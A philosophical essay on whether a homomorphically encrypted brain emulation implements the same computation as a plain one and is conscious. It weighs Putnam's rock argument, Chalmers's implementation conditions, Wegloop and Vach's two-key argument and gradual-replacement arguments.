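Putnam later turned against functionalism. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary physical system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996) sets out the proof step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* before answering it.

The trick is easy to perform. Take a traffic-light controller with three states, which goes from green to amber to red and back to green. Then watch a rock for six minutes. Radiation from its surroundings keeps altering the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let r1 stand for all the states it passes through in the first minute, r2 for those of the second, and so on:

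| Minute starting at | State of the rock | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | r1 | Green |
| 12:01 | r2 | Amber |
| 12:02 | r3 | Red |
| 12:03 | r4 | Green |
| 12:04 | r5 | Amber |
| 12:05 | r6 | Red |

If we define "green" as "r1 or r4", "amber" as "r2 or r5" and "red" as "r3 or r6", the rock goes through the controller's states in the right order. The same method works for an automaton with a billion states, even if the automaton describes six minutes of somebody's mental life. Searle made a similar but less detailed argument that his wall, under the right interpretation, runs the word processor WordStar.

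The encrypted computer can look like another such rock. Its memory seems meaningless without a decoding map (the rule that assigns a program state to each physical state), so one may suspect that the map, rather than the computer, supplies the computation.

### What Chalmers requires

Chalmers thinks that Putnam set the standard for implementation too low. His own account, written in 1993 and published in part in 1994, appeared in full as *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012). Its basic idea is that a system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. The rock does not meet this standard because it mirrors only a single run of the computation.

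First, the transitions the rock did make were not reliable. Had a passing truck shaken it at 12:02, it might have entered a state that is not in the table, whereas a real controller goes reliably from amber to red. Second, if the controller also has a flashing state for faults, the table above assigns no state of the rock to it, so there is no fact about what the rock would have done from there. Chalmers requires that, for every line of the machine table, *if* the system were in any state that counts as P, it *would* go to a state that counts as P's successor.

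He then shows that this condition is still too easy to meet. Suppose the object contains a clock, a part that reliably steps through a sequence of states, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. We can assign the actual run to dial position 1 and use other positions for the states that the run never visits. Every object with a clock and a dial then implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers attributes this problem to the automata's lack of input. Without input, an automaton can only follow a fixed sequence of states, but a mind has to be able to respond differently to different events.

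This mapping is harder to construct when the program takes inputs. If the light stays green until a pedestrian presses a button, the rock doesn't implement the program, because it would have moved on to r2 whether or not anybody pressed the button. But the mapping still works for objects that keep a complete record of their inputs. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs zero for every input with one that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero either way. With a dial and an input record added, the first machine implements the prime tester, because each possible record can stand for whatever state the prime tester would have reached.

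Chalmers closes this loophole by giving the states parts. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of values, like the contents of a computer's registers, and a rule for each entry gives its next value as a function of the earlier entries and the input. To implement one, a physical system must meet three conditions:

1. Each entry in the list corresponds to a separate physical region, which can vary independently of the others.
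2. The transitions come out right for every combination of values and every input, including combinations that never occur.
3. The state of the regions causes the next state, so that if a rule makes one entry depend on two others, changing either of the two regions changes the third as the rule requires.

The prime tester needs separate entries for the number, the current divisor and the remainder. The lazy machine has no region that acts as the divisor, so it no longer qualifies. An automaton with 1,000 entries and ten possible values for each has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and each must lead to the right successor. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary assignment of states would meet this condition at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

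The account still has problems. In principle, a system in which every part copies the whole previous state could count as implementing almost any automaton. With three parts, it would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps, so no such system will occur in practice. Chalmers still wants to exclude it, perhaps by requiring one uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he doesn't work out the details. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argues that when these automata are finite and take no input, they too have trivial implementations.

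In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues against relying on what would have happened. He makes a weaker claim than Putnam did, which is that over a finite period every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, meaning the states the automaton goes through on one run. If experience depends only on what actually happens, a trace might be enough. Chalmers acknowledges a related puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin about whether blocking a currently idle connection could remove somebody's experience. These are serious worries about computational functionalism, but they don't help distinguish an encrypted machine from a plain one running the same circuit, since both have the same unused possibilities.

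### One gate at a time

To test the encrypted machine, use decryption as the decoding map. In the toy integer scheme with key 101, the remainder after division by 101 is even for a 0 and odd for a 1. All four cases of AND, which the machine performs by multiplication, come out right:

| Hidden bits | Ciphertexts | Product | Remainder | Decrypts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 305 × 408 | 124,440 | 8 | 0 |
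| 0 and 1 | 305 × 510 | 155,550 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 714 × 408 | 291,312 | 28 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 714 × 510 | 364,140 | 35 | 1 |

We can prove the general rule instead of relying on the four examples, which prove little because Putnam could produce as many as we liked. If the two remainders multiply to less than 101, their product is the remainder of the new ciphertext, and a product is odd only when both factors are odd. The gate therefore works for every pair of ciphertexts with remainders up to 10, however large the ciphertexts are. XOR works for a similar reason, and if every gate gives the correct output for every input, so does any circuit built from them.

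The operator of an encrypted computer fixes the key before the run, and with it the map from the machine's physical states to the program's states. The same map would have worked if the emulated person had seen a different film or had been a different person. Putnam's rock has no such map, because Putnam has to observe the rock first and then write a map to fit what it did.

It also works when someone interferes in the middle of a run, for example by adding 1 to the stored 714 to flip its hidden bit. The machine then multiplies 715 by 510 and gets 364,650, which decrypts to 0, the correct result for 0 AND 1. This change doesn't require the key, and everything the machine computes afterwards decrypts to what the plain circuit would have computed after the same flip.

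Very noisy ciphertexts decrypt incorrectly. But Chalmers allows a mapping to leave out states that the system cannot reach, and bootstrapping reduces noise, which keeps the machine from reaching almost all of these states. The remaining errors are rarer than those of ordinary memory chips, and his conditions require only that the system be reliable.

The simplest design also meets the requirement of separate regions, because each wire's ciphertext has its own stretch of memory and an operator can overwrite one without changing the rest. Practical schemes that pack several bits into one ciphertext meet it less clearly, because those bits share a region. But Chalmers admits that his rule may be too strict even for ordinary computers, since virtual memory moves values around and stores them wherever there is space. He suggests that some weaker kind of independence might be enough. Packed bits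 can still vary independently of one another, so they would probably satisfy a weaker rule.

Chalmers points out that a system can implement one program by implementing another, as happens whenever a computer runs an interpreter. This answers the objection that the machine is really running a different program, one that manipulates ciphertexts. The machine does run that program, but the arithmetic on ciphertexts is the lower-level program through which it implements the brain emulator. The machine only multiplies large numbers in the same sense that an ordinary computer only switches voltages.

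On Chalmers's account, the encrypted computer runs the emulation. The account doesn't limit how hard the decoding map can be to compute, or require anyone to have the map. A picky theorist can propose such a limit, but must defend it as an addition to the account.

### Do scattered ciphertexts make up a physical state?

In an ordinary memory cell, the voltages that count as 1 form a single range, but the ciphertexts that count as 1 are scattered among those that count as 0. With key 101, for example, 404 and 505 both stand for 0, while 405 and 506 both stand for 1. Someone who thinks a physical state must be more unified than this might deny that "holding an encryption of 1" is a state of the machine at all.

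That person can't rely on Chalmers for this point. Chalmers considers the objection that Putnam uses unnatural, patched-together states, but he declines to use it because he sees no suitable objective line between natural and unnatural states. The line would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. He instead argues that the rock would not have gone through the right states in other circumstances, and this argument doesn't rule out the encrypted machine, which would have.

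His suggestion about uniform mechanisms doesn't obviously exclude the machine either, because the same multiplication procedure handles every pair of ciphertexts. The machine would fail a stricter test of uniformity that required all the physical states that count as 1 to share some simple physical property. But it isn't clear why sharing such a property should matter if the mechanism works equally well without it.

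Kanai and Ma (2026) give a stricter account in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They agree that implementation requires a map that preserves transitions across inputs and perturbations, but they don't think implementation is enough for consciousness. The system must also *intrinsically realize* the computation, which means that the groups of physical states must be the system's own distinctions, not labels assigned by an observer. They worry about a code that tracks a computation across ordinary inputs but stops tracking it when someone perturbs the system.

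Several of their conditions can be checked directly. Physical processes inside the system must carry it from one group to the next, and they do. Interventions must have systematic effects on which group comes next, as adding 1 does. The current group, the intervention and the input must together determine the next group, and in the toy scheme they do as long as the noise stays low. For example, multiplying an encryption of 1 by an encryption of 0 gives an encryption of 0, whichever of the many possible ciphertexts the machine holds.

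An arbitrary grouping of the ciphertexts wouldn't behave like this. An observer who tries the wrong key, 89, reads 714 as 0 and 510 as 1, but reads their product as 1, although 0 AND 1 is 0. So the observer can't group the ciphertexts however they like. The grouping made by key 101 looks strange, but it matches a pattern in the machine's behavior that someone who had never heard of encryption could in principle discover.

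Kanai and Ma's remaining requirement is harder to apply. The groups must get their identity from their causal role, and that role must show up in *admissible* interventions and readouts, meaning those that belong to the system's physical organization. Kanai and Ma don't discuss encrypted machines, so it's unclear whether decryption is an admissible readout. A strict theorist could argue that inside the computer, the difference between an encrypted 0 and an encrypted 1 leads only to further differences of the same kind, none of which we can describe without the key. This argument is less convincing when the key is in use. If a decryption chip connects the computer to a loudspeaker, for example, changing an encrypted 0 to an encrypted 1 can determine whether the speaker plays "yes" or "no".

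*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough comparison from neuroscience. It treats a pattern of activity as a representation if we can consistently decode the expected content from it and if intervening on it changes behavior in the expected way. The paper uses homomorphic encryption as an extreme case of a system that computes systematically although its representations have no straightforward format. With the key, the bits hidden by the encryption meet both criteria. So even when a computer's memory looks like noise, something orderly may be going on in it.

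### One ciphertext, two computations

The wrong key failed in the last example, but Wegloop and Vach describe a machine with two keys that both work. They use it to argue that nobody can simulate consciousness.

Their scheme leaves out the noise, so the remainder after division by the key is the bit itself. This makes it possible to pick numbers that have the right remainder for two keys at once:

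| Ciphertext | Bit under key 3 | Bit under key 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

The machine multiplies 10 by 16 and gets 160. Under key 3, it has computed 1 AND 1, and dividing 160 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1. Under key 5, it has computed 0 AND 1, and dividing 160 by 5 leaves a remainder of 0. Wegloop and Vach work through a circuit with ten gates and nine input bits. The ciphertext 15, 6, 10, 16, 16, 15, 10, 6, 10 stands for 001110101 under key 3 and 010110010 under key 5. The machine runs the circuit once and outputs −1,223,600,000, which decrypts correctly to 1 under key 3 and to 0 under key 5. Wegloop and Vach also show how to use Euclid's algorithm to find suitable numbers for any two different primes.

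Now replace the ten gates with an emulator of a person in a room with a screen. Let video A show somebody asking "What is your name?", and let video C show a cat playing with yarn. Wegloop and Vach's argument then runs as follows:

1. Assume that a program that behaves just like a person, given the same input, has the same experience as the person.
2. Encrypting A under the first key, running the emulator on the ciphertext and decrypting the result gives what the person would do on seeing A. So the experience is that of being asked one's name.
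3. Doing the same with C under the second key gives what the person would do on seeing C. So the experience is that of watching a cat.
4. By careful choice of numbers, A and C have the same ciphertext. The computer therefore does exactly the same thing in both cases.
5. If the experience depends only on the program and its input, and not on where the input came from, it must be the same in both cases. But watching a cat is not like being asked one's name.

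One could give up the assumption in step 5 and let the history of the ciphertext matter. Wegloop and Vach reply that the same ciphertext might have come from a random number generator, so nobody could tell which history would produce the intended experience. This reply seems inadequate, because an operator who wanted the experience of A could encrypt A. But letting history matter has a serious problem: two computers in the same physical state could then have different minds, which conflicts with the natural supervenience that Taylor assumes.

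Functionalists could also reject step 1, because it ties experience to outward behavior and they care about inner organization as well. But the argument still works if they restate the step in terms of inner organization, because the machine implements the emulator's inner organization under both keys.

The argument works only if a run has just one experience, which it doesn't establish. Chalmers rejected that idea in 1996 for reasons unrelated to encryption. He argued that a powerful computer could run two complex AI programs at once, and if each were enough for a mind, we should expect two minds. He suggested attributing a mind to a physical system together with an automaton it implements, rather than to the system alone. On that view, the two-key machine has one mind watching a cat and another being asked its name.

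### From two experiences to all of them

Wegloop and Vach consider a fallback assumption that removes the contradiction: a computation creates every conscious experience that we can interpret it as simulating. They reject it because they think it leads to absurdity. In a box of shaking sand with enough grains, we can pick out a set of yes-or-no facts about the grains' positions that happens to match the emulator's input at the start. They calculate that if there are, say, twice as many facts to choose from as bits in the file, the wait until some such set also matches the emulator's output shrinks toward zero as the files grow longer. The sand would then have the experience too, along with countless others, and it would make no sense to speak of simulating one experience in particular.

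But this example has the same problem as Putnam's rock. The sand matches the emulator only at the beginning and the end, and only after someone has searched for the facts that make it match. Nothing in the sand corresponds to the steps in between, and with a different input the chosen grains would almost certainly have given the wrong output. Replacing "can be interpreted as simulating" with "implements, by Chalmers's conditions" excludes the sand but still includes the two-key machine.

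The machine should still count, because it really performs both computations. Replacing 10 with 15 changes the bit under key 3 and leaves the bit under key 5 alone, while replacing it with 16 does the opposite. In effect, each number stores a pair of bits, and the machine works on both at once. Whoever prepared the ciphertext had to have both videos. Calling the ciphertext ambiguous is a little misleading, since it holds two messages the way a stereo recording holds two channels.

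The machine also runs the circuit a third time, on the last binary digit of each ciphertext. That digit shows whether the number is odd or even, which follows the same rules for multiplication, addition and subtraction, so the circuit operates correctly on it too. In the table above, 15 is odd and the others are even, so this third reading gives 1, 0, 0 and 0. Nobody encoded a video in these digits, so the emulator's circuit is running on scrambled data, and a scrambled brain state is presumably not a state of anyone. A functionalist who counts minds should therefore consider which states the computation goes through as well as which circuit it runs.

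### What changes in a secure scheme

Wegloop and Vach say their scheme isn't necessarily secure. Their machine also has no evaluation key, unlike secure schemes, and this difference matters more for the argument about experience. They build the encrypted emulator to be independent of the key, which the argument requires because the computer has to do exactly the same thing in both cases.

In a secure scheme, however, a long computation requires bootstrapping, for which the machine needs the encrypted secret key. Someone who encrypts A under one key and C under another gives the machine two different evaluation keys. Even if the videos' ciphertexts were identical, the total inputs would differ, and step 5 would no longer apply.

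An evaluation key normally works with only one secret key, because the published material fixes the secret key, even though nobody can efficiently work out what it is. For example, suppose a scheme based on learning with errors uses a secret list of 700 numbers and arithmetic modulo a prime near 2³², which allows about 2²²⁴⁰⁰ possible keys. The operator typically publishes many encryptions of 0. Each can be used to test a proposed key, because subtracting what the correct key predicts leaves only a small error. If the allowed errors cover about 2²⁰ of the 2³² possible values, a wrong key passes one test with a probability of 1 in 4,096. The probability that any wrong key passes 4,000 tests is below 1 in 2²⁵⁰⁰⁰.

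Bootstrapping also eliminates the odd-and-even reading, ending the extra computation at the first refresh. Refreshing a ciphertext should leave its bit unchanged, and decrypting with the right key shows that it does. But the last digit of the new ciphertext has no particular connection to the last digit of the old one, so under the odd-and-even reading the bit appears to flip for no reason about half the time.

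A designer could probably make two computations share a secure ciphertext by choosing all the published numbers to suit two keys, much as existing schemes pack several bits together. But there would again be two sets of data because someone supplied two. We have no reason to expect a second person in an ordinary encrypted emulation, which has one key and one brain state.

### Is computation ambiguous anyway?

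Some philosophers and physicists think ordinary computers already have the problem that Wegloop and Vach find in encrypted ones. *Grounded Computation & Consciousness* (2024) distinguishes two senses of "ambiguity". The first is that many machines can run the same program, which is harmless and is what multiple realizability leads us to expect. The second is that one machine can fit many descriptions, which causes trouble if each description comes with its own experience.

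*Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* (Stoica, 2023) describes a device with a knob, a switch and a pointer, each with two positions. The pointer moves to *y* only when the knob is at *b* and the switch is at *c*. The device is an AND gate if those three positions are labeled "true" and an OR gate if they are labeled "false". There are eight ways to label the positions, and Stoica considers all of them equally valid. He treats homomorphic encryption as another relabeling, which changes the form of the computation but not the computation itself. He concludes that if a computer has a mind at all, it has many contradictory minds, and that human minds are therefore not computations.

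The gate is a weaker example than it looks, because swapping "true" and "false" everywhere changes what we call the states but not how they lead to one another, which is how functionalists define them. Kanai and Ma require the relevant structure to stay the same under such relabelings. Keys 3 and 5, however, pick out two sequences of states that can diverge, and no relabeling turns the cat video into a question about someone's name.

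Stoica makes a more ambitious claim, that a computer that processes one input also computes the results for all other possible inputs. He supports it with a program that computes the result for one input and then decodes that into the results for the rest. His definition of simulation requires only a map between states that preserves the order in which they follow one another, and the map may cover just a subset of the states. This allows Putnam's trick again, because a map can then pair the steps of one run with the steps of another, and the decoder can do any remaining computation.

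He requires so little because a universal computer can simulate machines whose parts are nothing like its own. If simulation had to preserve the arrangement of parts, he argues, no computer could be universal. This is a fair challenge to Chalmers's rule about separate regions, and it matters for an encrypted emulator that runs on a universal circuit, where the hidden program is part of the data. Chalmers's answer to the virtual memory problem may work here too. On that answer, the machine directly implements one large automaton, which has separate parts, and this automaton has a purely mathematical relation to the smaller one that interests us. Chalmers leaves open exactly what that relation should be.

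Even without tricks, one system may implement several complicated automata. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow this, so if the right computation is enough for a mind, one system might have several minds. He takes such cases to undermine the claim that computation is enough. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) lists a related "slicing" problem, in which one computation divides into several and seems to yield several experiences.

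Anyone who finds these results intolerable has a reason to give up computational functionalism. It is hard to see how the results could justify accepting plain computers but rejecting encrypted ones, because Stoica's gate is an ordinary gate and Shagrir's claim does not depend on encryption. If anything, a secure scheme leaves less room for unintended readings than a plain memory does, because every bootstrap is another test that a rival decoding map must pass.

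## The case for treating plain and encrypted computers alike

By Chalmers's standard, the encrypted computer runs the emulation. A picky theorist can accept this and still deny that running the emulation is enough for a mind. Five arguments count against this position. In all of them the key stays on the desk beside the machine, because a picky theorist rejects the encrypted emulation even then.

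### Work without workers

Taylor imagines a firm that uses brain emulations as employees. The firm would like to have the work done without anybody experiencing it, so it encrypts the emulations, runs them, and decrypts the results with a key it keeps on hand. If picky quasi-functionalism is true, the plan succeeds. Taylor thinks that the firm would then be getting something from nothing. The work could include papers about consciousness, and the firm could decrypt every state that the emulated brain went through as well as the finished papers. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

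1. The decrypted record is exactly what a conscious computation would have produced.
2. A process that produces such a record is conscious, unless somebody has cut out whatever made it conscious and patched up the behavior.
3. Encrypting a computation cuts nothing out.
4. So the encrypted run was conscious.

A picky theorist can attack step 2 with an example from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. A machine stores the list. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further reply from the interrogator, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine always has a sensible answer, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence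 of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every answer in advance.

Block was writing about thought and reason, but people who deny that the lookup table thinks are unlikely to accept that it feels. A machine can therefore produce the right results without doing any of the thinking, so step 2 is false as stated.

In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends asking where the table came from. The obvious way to make one is to run a model of a human brain on every possible input and record the outputs. The table's statements about consciousness would then originate with a mind elsewhere, like words heard over a cellphone. If someone instead picked the right table out of a vast bin of random ones, the consciousness was in whatever did the picking. Yudkowsky thinks that a table drawn by pure chance would not be conscious, so the principle is about where we should expect to find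 a mind, and it allows for exceptions by chance.

An encrypted run seems more like a computation than a lookup table. Suppose that three days into an encrypted run, an emulated worker makes a pun on something a colleague has just said. Nobody thought of the pun beforehand. The operator supplied only an encrypted brain state and the colleague's encrypted words, and decrypting the pun is no harder than decrypting any other remark of the same length. The pun must therefore have been worked out during the run. Block makes the same distinction in reply to the objection that every machine's intelligence is really its designers'. He says that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, however it got those methods.

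A lookup table also differs from an encrypted emulation in size. Yudkowsky calculates that a table for conversations of twenty remarks, with ten words per remark and a vocabulary of 850 words, would need 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. Doubling the conversation to forty remarks roughly squares that number, but only doubles the running time of an encrypted emulation. Some ordinary chips build their gates from small tables, with four entries for an AND gate, but they still compute because the output of one gate becomes an input to the next.

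*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that his machine's linguistic behavior, not the nature of its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the example does not count against an encrypted emulation, which behaves exactly like the plain one. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the table is mindless. A computer that runs for only an hour can reach only finitely many states, so an automatic procedure could unfold a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind into a tree of all its possible conversations, without a programmer writing any of the replies. McDermott regards the tree as an optimized version of the program with a shorter life, and argues that anyone who attributes beliefs to the program should also attribute them to the tree, though he leaves feelings aside. Yudkowsky would presumably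 answer that the thinking happened during the unfolding.

I don't think either outcome of this dispute helps the picky theorist. If McDermott is right, the lookup table isn't a counterexample to step 2. If Block is right, it is a counterexample, but the encrypted computer isn't a lookup table.

The picky theorist can better deny step 2 by admitting that the encrypted run does real computing, but saying that this kind of computing goes on without experience. On this view, the emulation writes papers about consciousness because it copies a brain that was conscious. This satisfies Yudkowsky's principle, since the papers trace back to a conscious person. But the same explanation works for the papers that a plain emulation writes, and the picky theorist thinks that emulation is itself conscious. So Taylor's argument fails as a proof, but the picky theorist still has to say why the two runs need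 different explanations.

### One more layer

A virtual machine is a program that imitates a computer so that other software can run on it as if on real hardware. For example, it lets a phone play games written for a discontinued console. According to Taylor, encryption with the key nearby is another such layer between software and hardware. Anyone who believes in digital minds has to accept some layers, so they need a reason to reject this one.

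Her argument needs two premises. The first is that a conscious emulation stays conscious when it runs on a virtual machine. This is hard to deny for anyone who accepts plain emulations, because cloud providers run much of their customers' software on virtual machines and sometimes move one between physical computers while it is running. It would be odd if such a move ended an emulated person's consciousness. The second premise is that encryption resembles a virtual machine in the ways that matter. To assess this premise, we need to know what makes two layers relevantly alike.

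Giving the same outputs isn't enough to justify treating two computers alike. A compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, may detect that Chalmers's prime tester prints zero whatever it finds, and delete the test. The program then gives the same outputs without testing anything. The same objection applies to McDermott's unfolded tree. He stresses that automatic rules could produce it, but automatic rules can also remove the steps that matter to a functionalist.

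A better criterion is whether the layer carries out each step of the program above it. A virtual machine does this by running one or more host instructions for each instruction of the guest program. Homomorphic encryption does it by running a block of arithmetic for each gate. By this criterion, encryption follows the program more faithfully than many compilers do, since it can't skip a step just because the result turns out not to matter.

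The picky theorist should deny the second premise, because virtual machines and homomorphic encryption differ in how the host handles the guest's data. When a guest program on a virtual machine compares two numbers and takes one of two branches, its host does different things depending on the result. A programmer can halt the host and find the guest's numbers in its memory. Under homomorphic encryption, the guest's data never affect which instructions the host carries out, and the host never contains those data in readable form. Some server processors encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the server's owner can't read it, but they decrypt each value before computing with it. A picky theorist can therefore accept a mind on one of those servers and still reject one run under homomorphic encryption.

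The point about branching is weak, because the same circuit doesn't branch in plaintext either. The point about readable data is stronger, because the difference is real and the comparison with virtual machines doesn't show that it is irrelevant to consciousness. The two-key machine of Wegloop and Vach processed two videos in one run, but that doesn't distinguish encrypted computers from ordinary ones, since ordinary hosts run several virtual machines at once.

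### Might we be encrypted ourselves?

Each of us knows that we are conscious. If we also knew that encrypted emulations never are, we could work out from an armchair that our world is not an encrypted simulation. Taylor offers this as a reason for doubt. She uses a parallel argument against people who say that no digital computer can be conscious. She doesn't think it likely that we live in a simulation, but she finds it presumptuous to rule it out on the basis of a philosophy of mind. We can put the encrypted version like this:

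1. If we know that encrypted minds are never conscious, we can know that we aren't encrypted minds.
2. We can't know that we aren't encrypted minds.
3. So we don't know that encrypted minds are never conscious.

This conclusion concerns only what we know, so a picky theorist who is 90% confident but doesn't claim knowledge can accept all three steps. Suppose this theorist would otherwise put the chance that our world is an encrypted simulation at 1 in 1,000. They think there is only a 10% chance that such a simulation contains anyone conscious, so the fact that they are conscious should lower their estimate to about 1 in 10,000, which isn't very presumptuous.

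The argument may also prove too much. If we replace "encrypted minds" with "lookup tables", the same argument seems to show that we don't know that lookup tables lack minds. Block considered a similar objection, which was to ask what he would say if humans turned out to process information just as his machine does. He compared this to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist has to admit that God would then exist, but needn't give up atheism. Block conceded that if "intelligence" refers to whatever humans do, he would have to call his machine intelligent in that case, but he was content to bet that humans do something else.

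A picky theorist can likewise deny step 2 by saying that we know we aren't encrypted, because we are conscious. But this claim is riskier than Block's. Block could cite research in cognitive psychology as evidence that people don't look up their answers in a table. We couldn't tell by observation from inside a simulation whether the computer running it encrypts its data, because encryption leaves all the emulated states as they were, so the picky theorist would have to rely on a theory of consciousness alone.

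But this is true of any theory that denies consciousness to something that could simulate our whole world. A reasonable theory may have to deny consciousness to some such things, perhaps including a table of everything that could ever happen to us. I would treat the argument as a warning against certainty. It gives us no reason to group encrypted computers with plain ones rather than with such tables.

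### Encrypting a mind one gate at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that two systems with the same functional organization have the same experiences, provided that we describe the organization in enough detail to fix how each system would behave in any situation. He isn't saying that exceptions are inconceivable, only that our world doesn't contain any. He gives two arguments, both about a brain that turns gradually into silicon. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.)

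In the fading qualia argument, surgeons replace your neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal just as the neurons did. Once they have replaced two neighbors, they can connect the chips directly. If the resulting all-silicon brain feels nothing, then your experience either vanished when they replaced one particular neuron or faded along the way. Chalmers thinks a sudden disappearance is very unlikely, because it would require a kind of jump that no other law of nature contains.

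Chalmers argues against fading with the case of Joe, who is halfway through having his neurons replaced by chips. Joe is at a basketball game, enthusing about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but if experience fades, he sees only a tepid pink. He is rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Searle had suggested that somebody like Joe might realize in horror that they were going blind while their voice went on describing the colors. Chalmers replies that nothing in Joe could amount to such a realization, because his remaining neurons do what they would have done anyway and the chips do what the old neurons did. He concludes that it is much more plausible that the experience doesn't fade.

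The dancing qualia argument makes the change sudden and reversible. Suppose that you see an apple as red and your silicon copy sees it as blue. If we go from you to the copy in ten steps, replacing a tenth of the brain each time, at least one step must make a noticeable difference to the color. We install the silicon circuit from that step next to the neural circuit it would replace, and add a switch that connects one or the other to the rest of your brain. As we flip the switch back and forth, your experience of the apple changes from red to blue and back. You are looking straight at the apple, but you notice nothing, because the rest of your brain receives the same signals from either circuit. The argument works equally well if the silicon circuit makes your experience dimmer instead of bluer.

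Chalmers did not apply these arguments to encryption, which could not yet do this kind of computing in 1995, but they are easy to adapt. Begin with a plain emulation, which the picky theorist agrees is conscious, and encrypt it gradually:

1. Pick one gate. Encrypt the bits that enter it, evaluate the gate on the ciphertexts, decrypt the result and hand it to the rest of the emulation.
2. Encrypt a neighboring gate as well, and leave out the decryption and re-encryption between the two.
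3. Continue until every gate is encrypted. The machine then encrypts only what the emulated person sees and hears, and decrypts only what the person does.

The operator needs the key at every intermediate stage, so the adapted argument applies only while the key is available.

The adaptation is stronger than the original in one respect. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* questions whether anyone could build Chalmers's chips, because neurons also communicate through the exact paths of chemicals, and a chip that reproduced all of this might have to be a neuron. This doubt doesn't apply to gates, because the encrypted gate gives the same bit as the plain one, apart from very rare errors.

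Encrypted gates are far slower than plain ones, and Chalmers notes that his switch wouldn't work between circuits of very different speeds. He suggests slowing down the rest of the system. This is simple in an emulation, because the operator can pause the rest at each step until the encrypted part catches up. Chalmers admits that a change of speed alone could still alter experience, but he finds this possibility arbitrary.

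Some theorists may hold that an emulation loses its experience when its gates are encrypted one by one. They must then accept either that encrypting a single gate removes all of the experience, or that partway through, the emulated Joe is sane, attentive and mistaken about nearly everything he feels. In the switching version, the operator runs a plain color circuit and an encrypted one in parallel and alternates between them many times in each emulated second. The emulated person's experience of the apple's color may come and go, but he calmly keeps describing a red apple.

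The best reply is that a rational, attentive person can be so badly mistaken. Schwitzgebel raised what he calls an audience problem for the original argument, which the essay against computational functionalism summarizes. Chalmers is addressing people who don't believe the all-silicon person's reports of being conscious, and they have no obvious reason to believe a half-silicon person's reports either. Similarly, a picky theorist who dismisses what the fully encrypted emulation says about itself doesn't have to believe the half-encrypted one.

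This reply is consistent, but it creates a bigger problem for a picky theorist than for someone who thinks that only brains are conscious, because the fading qualia argument is one of the main reasons for believing in digital minds. Taylor lists it as one of hers. A theorist who accepts the argument for silicon but rejects it for ciphertext needs to explain why Joe's mistakes are unbelievable in the first case and acceptable in the second. If she rejects it in both cases, she needs other grounds for thinking that the plain emulation is conscious.

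A picky theorist could also deny that the replacement preserves organization, because the encrypted circuit's ciphertexts keep differences that plaintext gates would erase. But decryption removes those differences before they can affect the rest of the emulation, and Chalmers requires only enough detail to fix behavior. His reason for not requiring more is that the molecules in our brains change constantly while our neurons go on doing the same jobs. If details below the functional level could change our experience, our own qualia might be changing all the time without our noticing. A picky theorist who thinks finer causal details matter has to say which ones do, and why the constant molecular changes in our brains don't.

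### From inverted voltages to ciphertext

The replacement argument varies how much of the emulation is encrypted. We can also vary how strangely the machine encodes its bits across the whole emulation. Each machine in the table computes 1 AND 1.

| Encoding | What stands for 1 | One AND gate | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | High voltage | High and high give high | Nothing |
| Inverted | Low voltage | Low and low give low | The labels are reversed |
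| Error-correcting | 111, or 111 with one digit wrong | 110 and 111 give 110, which the machine corrects to 111 | Several patterns stand for one bit |
| Masked | Two digits that differ | 01 and 10 give 10 | No single digit reveals the bit |
| Toy encryption | A number that leaves an odd remainder after division by 101 | 714 × 510 = 364,140 | The key takes no part in the calculation |
| Secure encryption | The same, with an enormous key and enormous numbers | The same multiplication | Nobody is known to be able to find the key efficiently |

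Inverted voltages are common in electronics. If high voltage stood for 1, the gate in that row would count as an OR gate, as in Stoica's relabeling. It is hard to believe that an emulation could stop being conscious because an engineer swapped the two voltages throughout the machine.

The next row uses a simple error-correcting code, in which the machine stores three copies of each bit and takes the majority value. The gate can fail if two inputs have errors in different places. For example, 110 and 011 both stand for 1, but combining them digit by digit gives 010, which stands for 0. The machine therefore has to correct errors before too many build up, much as an encrypted computer has to remove noise. Servers commonly protect their memory with more efficient codes, so a theory that accepted the earlier rows but rejected this one would exclude much of the hardware on which people might actually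 run emulations. Aaronson describes a computer that runs a whole brain simulation three times and takes a majority vote, and asks whether this would produce three copies of your consciousness. That is a hard question, but people who think one run would be conscious are unlikely to think that running it three times would produce no consciousness at all.

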